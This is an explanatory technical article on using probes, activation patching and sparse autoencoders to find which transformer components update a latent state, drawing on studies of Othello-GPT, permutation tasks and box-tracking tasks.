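# Using sparse autoencoders to find which transformer components update a latent state

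## Latent state, state updates and the parts of a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It predicts the next token in a sequence, where a token may be a word, a piece of a word, or a move in a game. Good predictions often depend on a latent state, an unobserved situation that no single token specifies, such as where the pieces are on a board or which box contains an apple. Some transformers represent this state in their activations, the vectors of numbers they compute while making a prediction, and the representation changes as new tokens arrive.

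Finding the parts of the network that make those changes is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If one of those directions tracks part of the latent state, a researcher can ask which parts of the transformer wrote it. Both "state" and "wrote" need definitions before that question can have a clear answer.

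### States and updates

A latent state changes by a rule:

new state = f(old state, event)

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) write this as qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ) in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, where qₜ is the state after t inputs, σₜ is the latest input and δ corresponds to f. Their simplest example is a single bit with two possible events, "toggle the bit" and "do nothing". Under this definition, future states depend only on the current state and later inputs, so the current state contains everything about the past that affects future states.

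The rule f describes the task, but a network can get the right answers without applying f to one event at a time. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any such system with finitely many states in far fewer layers than there are events.

The board game Othello is one of three small tasks that recur in research on state updates. Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require every move to outflank at least one opposing disc, which means enclosing a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the mover's colour. All the outflanked discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. In the federation's sample game, Black opens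 on C4, which flips the white disc on D4, and White replies on C3, which flips it back. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, although neither token in the transcript "C4, C3" refers to that square.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to extend such transcripts with legal moves. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and its training data contained neither the rules nor the board.

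*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) splits a game like this into a starting board, an update rule that takes a move and a board and returns the next board, and a validation rule that takes a board and returns the legal moves. One variant keeps Othello's starting board and validation rule but flips only the two outermost discs in an outflanked line, so the same transcript can lead to a different board than in standard Othello. Changing the state and reading it are therefore separate operations, even though a model's predictions depend on both.

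The permutation task is more abstract. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) gave transformers sequences of instructions for reordering a row of objects. The instruction 42315 moves the first object to position four, the second to position two, and so on, which turns ABCDE into DBCAE. If the next instruction is 12534, the order becomes DBAEC. The current order is the state, and each instruction is an event.

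The box task comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). A text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes up to 12 operations, and stops where the contents of one box should follow. Each operation puts an object into a box, removes one, or moves one between boxes. In an example from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Box 1 starts with a peach. The operations then put a watch into Box 1, remove a jar from Box 2, and move an apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The correct completion for Box 1 is the peach, the watch and the apple. Each operation changes at most two boxes and leaves at least five unchanged, whereas a permutation can move every object at once.

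### The residual stream as a sum

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the step for position t and layer ℓ as:

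r(t, ℓ+1) = r(t, ℓ) + Attn(t, ℓ) + MLP(t, ℓ)

At any layer, the residual stream is the embedding plus every attention and MLP output so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. An MLP's output is likewise the sum of its neurons' outputs. A component is a head, an MLP layer or a neuron, and its write is the vector it adds to the stream at one position.

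This makes "which component wrote it?" a question with a numerical answer. Suppose that the dot product of the stream with some direction d indicates whether D4 is black. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so:

d · stream = d · embedding + d · (write 1) + d · (write 2) + …

If the total is 5 and one MLP layer's write accounts for 4 of it, then that layer supplied most of the signal.

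Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used this property to find out how Othello-GPT represents empty squares. A square stops being empty once its token has appeared, so first-layer heads should be able to pass that information to later positions. They calculated what those heads write when copying a move and compared it with the direction that represents "this square is empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite. Classifying squares by this direction was 76.8% accurate before the first layer's heads wrote their output and 98.9% accurate just afterwards.

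Transformers complicate the arithmetic by rescaling the stream before each block reads it, with a scale that depends on the whole vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this step is linear if the analyst fixes the scale at its value for the given input. Writes can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove old information by writing its negative. Most importantly for state updates, a component that copied a fact from elsewhere gets the same credit as one that computed it.

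### What heads and neurons do

Attention heads move information between positions. A head's write at position i is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

write(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV

Here x(j) is the stream at position j as the head receives it, and W_OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from there. This is the output-value, or OV, path. The weights a(i, j) come from the query-key, or QK, path, which compares the streams at the two positions to determine where the head copies from. In Othello-GPT, for example, the QK path makes some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, while the OV path determines what each head writes about the selected squares. A head can contribute to an update through either path, by selecting the right source or by copying the right content.

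MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each neuron has an input vector and an output vector. The neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of the dot product of its input vector with the stream. The neuron multiplies its output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe the input vectors as pattern detectors. Because of the nonlinearity, a neuron can respond strongly to a combination of conditions and weakly to each one alone.

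In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda gives the example of a layer 5 neuron that seems to fire when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own (Nanda numbers the rows from zero). These squares lie on a diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move.

### Four roles in handling a state

That neuron uses the board but doesn't change it. Components that respond to a latent state can play at least four roles, shown here for Black's opening move on C4.

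| Role | What the write depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event | The new token | Marking that C4 has just received a disc |
| Changing the stored state | The new token and the old state together | Turning D4 from white to black |
| Copying the state forward | The old state | Keeping E5 white |
| Reading the state | The new state | Raising the scores of C3, E3 and C5, White's legal replies |

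Only the second is an update in the strict sense, because the network computes f only there. One way to tell the roles apart, suggested by the middle column, is to keep the event fixed and change the old state so that C4 no longer outflanks D4. A component that only detects the move should still write the same thing, while one that performs the flip should write something different.

Copying a latent state is easy to mistake for updating it. Information in the residual stream persists from layer to layer unless a component removes it, so no component needs to copy the state to later layers. But only attention heads can copy it to a later token position. A head that does this can strongly affect the final prediction without changing the state.

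The same confusion can affect evaluations. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that if no operation touches a box, a model can answer correctly by copying the initial description. Kim and Schuster reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which a classifier predicted the contents of seven beakers from a language model's activations. The original accuracy was about 75%, but 87.6% of the cases were trivial, either because the beaker's contents matched the initial description or because it ended up empty. The classifier scored 86.8% on those cases and 3.1% on the rest.

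Which components count as copying also depends on how the model encodes the state. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player whose turn it is. Because the players alternate, a disc that stays white switches label with every move, while a disc that flips keeps its label. The model therefore has to rewrite the labels of the discs that were not flipped.

One intermediate case is a direction that Nanda and colleagues found in Othello-GPT for whether the current move flips a disc. They describe it as the difference between the previous board and the current one. Computing that difference requires both the move and the previous board, so a component that computes it belongs in the second row of the table, even if another component later applies the result to the board.

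The second row may be empty for some models. Tang and colleagues found that language models on the box task collect the relevant facts only once they reach a query about a particular box, so they would have no stored state to change.

### Why single neurons and heads can mislead

A component may not have a single meaning, so an analyst may not find one neuron for "D4 flips". One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues explain why the residual stream is under pressure to use superposition. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the earlier neurons outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one. If features overlap, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one head may do different jobs in different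 contexts. The problem may be smaller in Othello-GPT than in other models, since its stream has 512 dimensions and the board has only 192 combinations of square and value.

The stream's individual coordinates don't help either, because the model would behave identically if we rotated the whole stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This is the main argument for learning a dictionary of directions from data.

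The argument is weaker for neurons than many researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could explain subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour, which made the neuron circuit as small as one built from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's summed output instead of the neurons' activations, and that choice alone made the circuits about 100 times larger. Subject-verb agreement doesn't involve a chain of state changes, though, so it is unclear how far the result applies to state updates.

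### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as the colour of D4, from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that quantity, but it may still be unclear whether the model or the probe computed it. Nanda and colleagues report that linear probes for black, white and empty squares in Othello-GPT reached at most 75% accuracy, while probes with a hidden layer reached 98.7%. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and empty reached 99.6%, which undercut the earlier evidence that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda guesses that the probes with a hidden layer had learned to combine whose turn it was with whose disc was on the square.

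A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information, or where in the network it first appears. Nanda trained one on layer 6, although the model's representation of the board was already complete by layer 4. Researchers have to intervene to test whether the model uses the information. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the residual stream along a probe's direction to change the colour of a disc, Othello-GPT's predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change.

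Activation patching is an intervention that doesn't require a probe. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one that differ in a chosen way, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run. In the permutation task, Li and colleagues changed only the first instruction and measured how far a patch moved the output back towards the clean answer:

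score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The score is near 1 if the patch restored the clean answer and near 0 if the patch had no effect.

A high score shows that the patched activation carries a difference that affects the output, but it doesn't identify the component's role. If D4 is black in the clean run and white in the corrupted one, patching the head that copies D4's colour to the final position can restore the prediction just as well as patching the component that flipped the disc. A low score is harder to interpret because other components can compensate for the patch. Nanda saw signs of this in Othello-GPT, where the final MLP layer appeared to adjust its output after a patch elsewhere.

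## Checking whether the model updates a state, and where

Searching for the component that updates a state only makes sense if the model keeps a running state. Some models may instead work out the answer only when a question arrives. The search would still return a result in such a model, because attribution methods always rank some component highest. Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers can check whether the model keeps a running state by comparing its activations with the patterns that different algorithms would produce.

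### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li and colleagues derived such patterns for the permutation task. They considered four algorithms that a transformer could use to find the order of the objects after each instruction.

The sequential algorithm applies one instruction per layer, which is the step-by-step simulation that the word "update" suggests. The order after three instructions appears at the third position, and the next layer combines it with the fourth instruction at the fourth position.

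The parallel algorithm finds every state in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. Such an algorithm exists for three objects, but probably not for five.

The associative scan merges neighbouring instructions into blocks, then merges the blocks. This works because grouping doesn't affect the result: for instructions a, b and c, combining a with b first gives the same final order as combining b with c first. Take these eight instructions for three objects:

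213, 132, 231, 132, 321, 132, 312, 321

In each layer, a position combines its own block with the block that ends just before it. The table shows the blocks that contribute to the final answer, with the instructions each block covers in brackets.

| After layer | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 (2) | 132 (4) | 132 (6) | 321 (8) |
| 1 | 312 (1–2) | 321 (3–4) | 231 (5–6) | 132 (7–8) |
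| 2 | | 132 (1–4) | | 321 (5–8) |
| 3 | | | | 312 (1–8) |

After three layers, position 8 holds 312, which turns ABC into BCA. Applying the instructions one at a time also ends at BCA, after passing through BAC, BCA, ABC, ACB, BCA, BAC and ACB, but it takes seven combining steps in a row.

Some of the intermediate results are not states. After layer 2, position 8 holds 321, the combined effect of the last four instructions. Applied to ABC, this would give CBA, an order that never occurs in the sequence. The model also doesn't use the order after seven instructions to compute the order after eight. Its last layer combines the order after the first four instructions with the effect of the last four, so the model never applies the rule f to the previous state and the latest instruction.

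The fourth algorithm adds a shortcut to the scan. A permutation's parity is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce, and even otherwise. Six of the eight instructions above are odd, so the combined effect of all eight must be even, which rules out three of the six possible orders. A transformer can compute parity in a few layers and use a scan to find the rest of the answer.

To tell these algorithms apart, Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer and used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. They corrupted the first instruction, then restored the clean activations at one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one. The prefix length needed to recover the clean answer shows how far the first instruction's influence has reached by that layer. In the example, it reaches position 1 in the embeddings, position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and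 position 8 after three.

| Algorithm | Clean prefix needed to restore the answer | Positions where a probe can read the state |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer with each layer | One more with each layer |
| Parallel | Short up to a fixed layer, then the whole sequence | All of them after a fixed layer |
| Associative scan | Twice as long with each layer | Twice as many with each layer |
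| Parity plus scan | Doubles for partial recovery; the whole sequence for full recovery once the model has computed parity | Twice as many with each layer, but parity is readable everywhere early on |

Recovery is only partial in the last row because the final position already holds the corrupted parity. A clean prefix can repair the rest of the answer, but the parity stays wrong if the corruption changed it.

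### Models trained on permutations

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 instructions for three objects and for five, and trained models to output the objects' order after every instruction. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with 12 layers. A model that applied one instruction per layer could apply only 12 of the 100, but one that doubled the number of instructions combined at each layer could cover them all in seven layers.

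Every model that Li and colleagues describe in detail matched either the associative scan or parity plus scan. They found no evidence of sequential simulation or a fully parallel solution. The probing results, patching results and attention patterns all agreed on which algorithm each model had learned. In one parity-type model for three objects, a head in an early layer paid significantly more attention to odd instructions at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the comparable scan-type model did so at more than 4% of them. Li and colleagues caution that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a match rules out the other candidates but doesn't prove that the model runs exactly the algorithm in the table.

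The choice between the two mechanisms could depend even on the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they were pretrained and the parity version if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Researchers need to run this check on the model they plan to study, since a result from another training run may not carry over.

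In a scan-type model, no single layer performs the update. The state after t instructions first appears after roughly log₂ t layers, which is about one layer for the second position and seven for the hundredth. Averaging attributions over all positions would therefore mix several layers together. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) also reports results on permutations of five objects which suggest that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. If so, a component that matters for ten instructions may matter little for twenty.

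### Models that write each state down

A transformer layer can use only what earlier layers have computed at previous positions. If the last layer finishes computing a state at one position, the early layers at the next position can't use it unless the model outputs the state as a token and reads it back. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, lets the model do this.

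Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a GPT-2-style transformer to read a full list of instructions and then write the state after each one, in order. Their main task had 60 possible states and 60 possible instructions.

Activation patching gave similar results at every step. Individual attention heads had little effect, but the first MLP layer had a large effect at the position of the current instruction, as did the late MLP layers at the position of the most recently written state. The first MLP layer mostly encodes the instruction. Attention heads then carry it to the last position, where the late MLP layers combine it with the old state. The final MLP layer accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit, the score the model assigns to that token before converting scores to probabilities.

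Zhang and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. There are 3,600 combinations of instruction and old state, and 60 of them lead to each new state. For each neuron, they compared the 60 combinations where it contributed most with the 60 that lead to each state. They assigned 90% of the neurons in the final MLP layer to a state this way. The criterion was lenient, since an overlap of 12 out of 60 was enough, although chance would give about one. The match was perfect for 15.5% of the neurons.

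An error test gives clearer evidence that the model updates the written state. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest written state with a false one, accuracy on the next state fell to 0.017, the rate expected from guessing among 60 states. False states further back made almost no difference. The model therefore depends on the previous state and the current instruction, as the definition of an update requires, and the researchers know at which position it combines them. But the old state is a visible token in this test, so the result doesn't show how a model would update a state it never writes down.

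In a variation closer to that case, they omitted some of the written states at random during training, so the model sometimes had to advance two or three steps at once. Probes then found the next three states in progressively later layers, and suppressing the first nearly eliminated the second. Transformers can therefore learn to simulate a few steps in sequence across layers, even though Li and colleagues found no such simulation in their models.

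### Pretrained models on the box task

Tang and colleagues looked for running states in pretrained language models with no extra training on the box task. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token before the answer. A "global" probe predicted which of the seven boxes held a given object, or that none did. A "local" probe predicted whether the object was in the box named in the question. They scored the probes only on objects mentioned in the text, because the answer for any other object is trivial.

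In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. The local probes reached almost 0.9, where chance was 0.5. The model represented the contents of one box but had no usable representation of all seven together.

Tang and colleagues also probed the operation phrases for the contents of the boxes each operation affected, in case the model kept a running record there, but they couldn't decode those contents. If the model instead applied the operations in order across layers once it read the question, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. But probes for the earlier contents worked less well and peaked at about the same depth as probes for the final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts in parallel at the end.

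### Binding identifiers and lookbacks

Research on simpler texts, in which nothing changes, suggests how a model can collect those facts. Given the sentence "The peach is in Box 1", the model attaches the same internal label, called a binding identifier, to the box and the peach. The identifier often encodes order, such as "second pair mentioned". To answer a question about Box 1, the model retrieves that box's identifier and finds the object with the same one.

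*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* calls this process a lookback. The model puts one copy of an identifier next to the information it may need later and another copy at the position where it needs it. The first copy is the address, the second is the pointer, and the information next to the address is the payload. An attention head's QK path matches the pointer to the address, and its OV path copies the payload to the pointer's position.

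Patching can show whether activations contain a value or a pointer to where that value appears in the text. In one experiment on Llama-3-70B, two characters in the original story filled containers with coffee and beer, and the correct answer was coffee. A second story used new drinks, reversed the order of the characters and objects, and had tea as its answer. The researchers patched activations from the second story's final token into the original run. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to tea, so by then the activations contained the drink itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which was wrong for both stories. At that depth the activations specified which drink to retrieve by its position in the text, and beer was in that position in the original story.

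*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found a similar arrangement in a model whose weights are mostly zero. The model had to track whether a variable called "current" was a set or a string. One head copied the variable's name onto the token that gave its type, and a head two layers later matched the name and retrieved the type.

Tang and colleagues found that the "put" operation extends this mechanism. CodeLlama used largely different heads to bind newly added objects to their boxes than it used for objects in the initial description, but it passed on positional information for both through much the same subspace of the residual stream. Putting a watch into Box 1 therefore adds another item for the model to find when asked what the box contains, without requiring it to revise a stored list of the contents.

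### Swaps that change the pointer

Swaps are a harder test because they make the initial pairing wrong. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks about R. A model could bind the sock to R as soon as it reads the swap. Or it could leave the original pairs alone and, when asked about R, replace R's identifier with that of S and fetch the sock from its original mention.

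Oh and Demberg's evidence from Gemma2-9B favours redirection. Information about the sock travelled directly from the word's original mention to the answer position, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. They also patched activations at the full stop after the swap and asked about each box in turn. If the model had stored the new arrangement there, one patch should have changed the answers for all the boxes, but it affected only the answer for the box named in the original question. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect across all three boxes.

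They then looked for the heads responsible, using path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. A circuit of 38 of the model's 672 heads was 89% accurate, compared with 100% for the full model and an average of 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The search covered only attention heads, so it does not show what the MLP layers contribute.

To find out what one group of heads did, Oh and Demberg replaced the heads' attention patterns at the colon with patterns from a second text. In the pointer test, the second text required the model to look in a different place. This raised the logit of the rabbit, the object at that place in the original text, by 6.79. In the content test, the second text had the same arrangement but different objects, and the logit of the new object, an egg, rose by only 0.26. The pointer test is more informative, because an attention pattern consists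 only of weights and we would expect a small content effect anyway.

A further experiment linked these heads to binding identifiers. Shifting their queries from one identifier towards another changed which pair received the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random shift of the same size. Shifting the matching keys as well reduced the rate to 12%, as expected if the heads compare identifiers. In the Llama models, however, most of the effect came from shifting the keys, and shifting the queries as well didn't cancel it. Different models may therefore share the general strategy but implement it differently.

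The names given to groups of heads also may not reliably describe what each head does. Oh and Demberg interpreted their groups using roles from an earlier entity-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined that circuit with automated systems and found that several heads labelled "value fetchers" did not consistently behave that way.

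### A removal tag that predicts errors

When an object is removed, the model must leave out something that the text still mentions. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama does this by tagging the object. Probes detected a removal signal at both the object's name and the box's number in the removal sentence, but only erasing the signal at the object's name restored the missing object. The tag that the model uses thus marks the object as removed without specifying which box it came from.

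The standard box task can't expose this shortcut because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations where the shortcut would fail and wrote 300 examples of each. The percentages are how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3; the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
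| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best single layer brought the object back in 66%, 73% and 24% of CodeLlama's failures, in the same order. This strongly supports the tag in the first two situations. The third also requires the model to take the order of the operations into account, and the larger model's near-perfect score suggests that it can do this somehow.

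The "remove" operation shows why this check should come before any search for components. A feature that fires on "the peach has been removed" would look like part of an update to Box 1. Only a test with a second box would show that the feature fires regardless of the box.

### What a failed or successful probe can establish

Tang and colleagues' probes show that a linear classifier can't read the state at the positions they tested, but more information may be present in another form. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, tested this with sentences such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", which name no object. They let a pretrained model process the whole text, kept its stored keys and values, and then hid everything except the swap sentence from the positions that produced the answer. The three unmodified models they tested named the right object at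 most 6% of the time. After they trained a small adapter that acted only at the question and answer positions, accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. The adapter never changed the stored keys and values, so they must already have contained the information.

Even so, the stored information wasn't an updated state in the case Wu and Shomali examined most closely. For the line of code a = b + 1, they traced it to the attention keys and values for the token "b", mainly in layers 12 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32. It included the value of b, and the adapted model added one only when the question asked for a. Without the adapter, the model used these keys and values mainly to determine which earlier line to read. Wu and Shomali acknowledge that the adapter may perform some computation itself.

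A powerful decoder can make a language model appear to track a state when the decoder is doing the tracking. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Binwen Liu (2026) tried to recover people's locations after every sentence of a story from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe that used one sentence at a time was 50.9% accurate. Adding a learned model of how locations change between sentences raised accuracy to 98.7% from the same activations. The second decoder could carry each location forward, so the activations needed only to describe the latest event. To test whether the language model keeps a running state, a probe should therefore use activations from one position at a time and carry no memory between positions.

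### Why the results differ

The permutation and box studies reach different conclusions about how transformers handle state changes, but they also used different tasks. Li and colleagues trained their models to output the state after every instruction. A pretrained model reading about boxes gets one question at the end, and the earlier text doesn't indicate which box it will concern. Keeping all seven boxes up to date would be unnecessary for most questions.

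The tasks also differ in that the answer to the box task is a word that has already appeared in the text, while no instruction in the permutation task contains the final order, so the model has to compose the instructions. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason for the disagreement, because a model that can find the right word in the text has less need to represent the changing state.

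Training is a third difference. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 20 epochs on permutations alone, which gives a specialised mechanism time to develop. Tang and colleagues used pretrained models without fine-tuning them, and Oh and Demberg tested instruction-tuned models on a single swap. Because the studies differ in all these factors at once, comparing them can't show which factor matters most. Fine-tuning a model to report every box after every operation would help separate these factors.

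### Deciding where to look

A researcher first chooses examples in which the state changes and copying the initial description gives the wrong answer. They can then train memoryless probes to predict the whole state from activations at the event's position, before any question appears, and compare the probes' accuracy across layers and sequence lengths. Prefix patching shows how the event's influence travels. If the task has a separate question, patching just after the event and asking about several parts of the state tests whether the model stored the whole update there.

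| Result | Where to look for the responsible components |
|---|---|
| The whole new state is readable at the event's position, at a similar depth in short and long sequences | At the event, in the layers just before the state becomes readable |
| The state becomes readable in later layers as the sequence grows, and the necessary prefix lengthens with depth | Across layers, treating each position or sequence length separately |
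| Only the part that the question asks about is readable, and only once the question appears | At the query, in the heads that select a source and retrieve its contents |

Othello-GPT probably fits in the first row, because its board is readable after each move. Models that write out a chain of thought also belong there, and for them the event is the position of the latest written state. For a scan-type model, the dictionary may need features for both states and the combined effect of several instructions. For a model that resolves the state at the query, features for binding identifiers and removal tags are more promising targets than features for the contents of each box.

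A single model can need more than one row. CodeLlama writes a removal tag when it processes the operation but determines a box's contents only at the question. Both positions therefore need to be examined to find where the tag comes from and where the box's contents are updated.

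## Training a sparse autoencoder and choosing which activations to decompose

Once these checks have narrowed down the layers and positions, a researcher needs to decompose the activations there. Probes can do this only for quantities that someone has labeled. A model that merges instructions into blocks, or tags an object as removed, uses intermediate quantities that a list of states would omit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find such quantities because it learns directions from the activations without labels. Those directions depend on its loss function and on which activations it is trained to reconstruct.

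### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here σ is a function that sets some values to zero, x̂ is the reconstruction, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. There are many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise this loss over a large set of activations:

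loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which tends to reduce the number of features the SAE uses. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every direction would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix each length at one.

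Suppose the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6), λ = 1, b_dec = 0, and the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Here are three possible encodings.

| Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1.5) | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

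Using d₃ alone incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using d₁ and d₂, although both give a perfect reconstruction. The loss doesn't depend on which directions the transformer uses. If d₁ stood for "C4 has just received a disc" and d₂ for "D4 was white", and the two often occurred together, the SAE could learn one feature for the combination even if the transformer stored the two facts separately. A feature that responds to both the event and the old state is therefore only weak evidence that the transformer has combined them.

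The encoding with the lowest loss also gets the magnitude wrong, because reducing the activation from 2 to 1.5 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. This bias is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give a simpler example, in which an SAE with one feature reconstructs the number 1 as 1/2. In attribution, shrinkage makes a feature's contribution look smaller than it is.

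### Deciding which features are active

The encoder also has to compute a good encoding in a single step. Suppose its weights for each feature equal that feature's decoder direction. In the example, the three dot products with x are then 1.2, 1.6 and 2, all positive because the directions overlap. σ is usually the ReLU function, which only sets negative values to zero, so all three features would be active and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct size. Lowering every encoder bias by 1.6 turns off the two unwanted features, but it also reduces the third feature from 2 to 0.4.

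The main SAE variants separate the choice of active features from the estimate of their strength.

| Variant | Which features stay active | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Those above zero after the bias | 0.4 with a bias of −1.6 |
| TopK | The k largest at each token | 2 with k = 1 |
| BatchTopK | The n × k largest across a batch of n tokens | 2 if it ranks high enough in the batch |
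| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold for each feature | 2 with thresholds of 1.8 |
| Gated | Those that pass a separate on-off test | 2 if only the third feature passes |

Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty only to the test that decides whether a feature is active, not to the feature's magnitude. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for similar reconstruction quality.

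Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, replacing the L1 penalty with a direct count of active features. A count is hard to optimise because a small change in a feature's activation threshold usually doesn't change it, so training gets no gradient. They used the activations just above or below the threshold to estimate the average effect of moving it. With the same number of active features, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs.

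TopK needs no penalty, but it uses the same number of features for every token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead fixed the total number of active features across a batch, and the number per token ranged from one to more than 80. This seems useful for state updates, since a move that flips six discs may need more features than a move that flips one. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, so a token's features no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

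TopK keeps only the k strongest features, which makes it harder to follow a state over time. A feature for "D4 is black" could disappear after a move because D4 flipped or because k other features became stronger than it. Checking the feature's value before the TopK step would distinguish the two cases. JumpReLU and BatchTopK avoid the problem after training because each feature only has to pass a threshold.

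Some features may also stop firing during training. An extra loss term, AuxK, trains these "dead" features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that this leaves almost no dead features.

### Measuring the result

The standard measures are reconstruction error, the average number of active features per token (L0), and the effect on the language model when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Researchers often report the last as "loss recovered":

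loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal prediction loss is 3.0. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 3.2, and replacing it with zeros raises it to 7.0, so the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. If the loss with zeros were 13.0, the same 0.2 rise would mean 98% recovered, so percentages from different layers aren't directly comparable.

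The measures can also give different rankings. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tested, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level.

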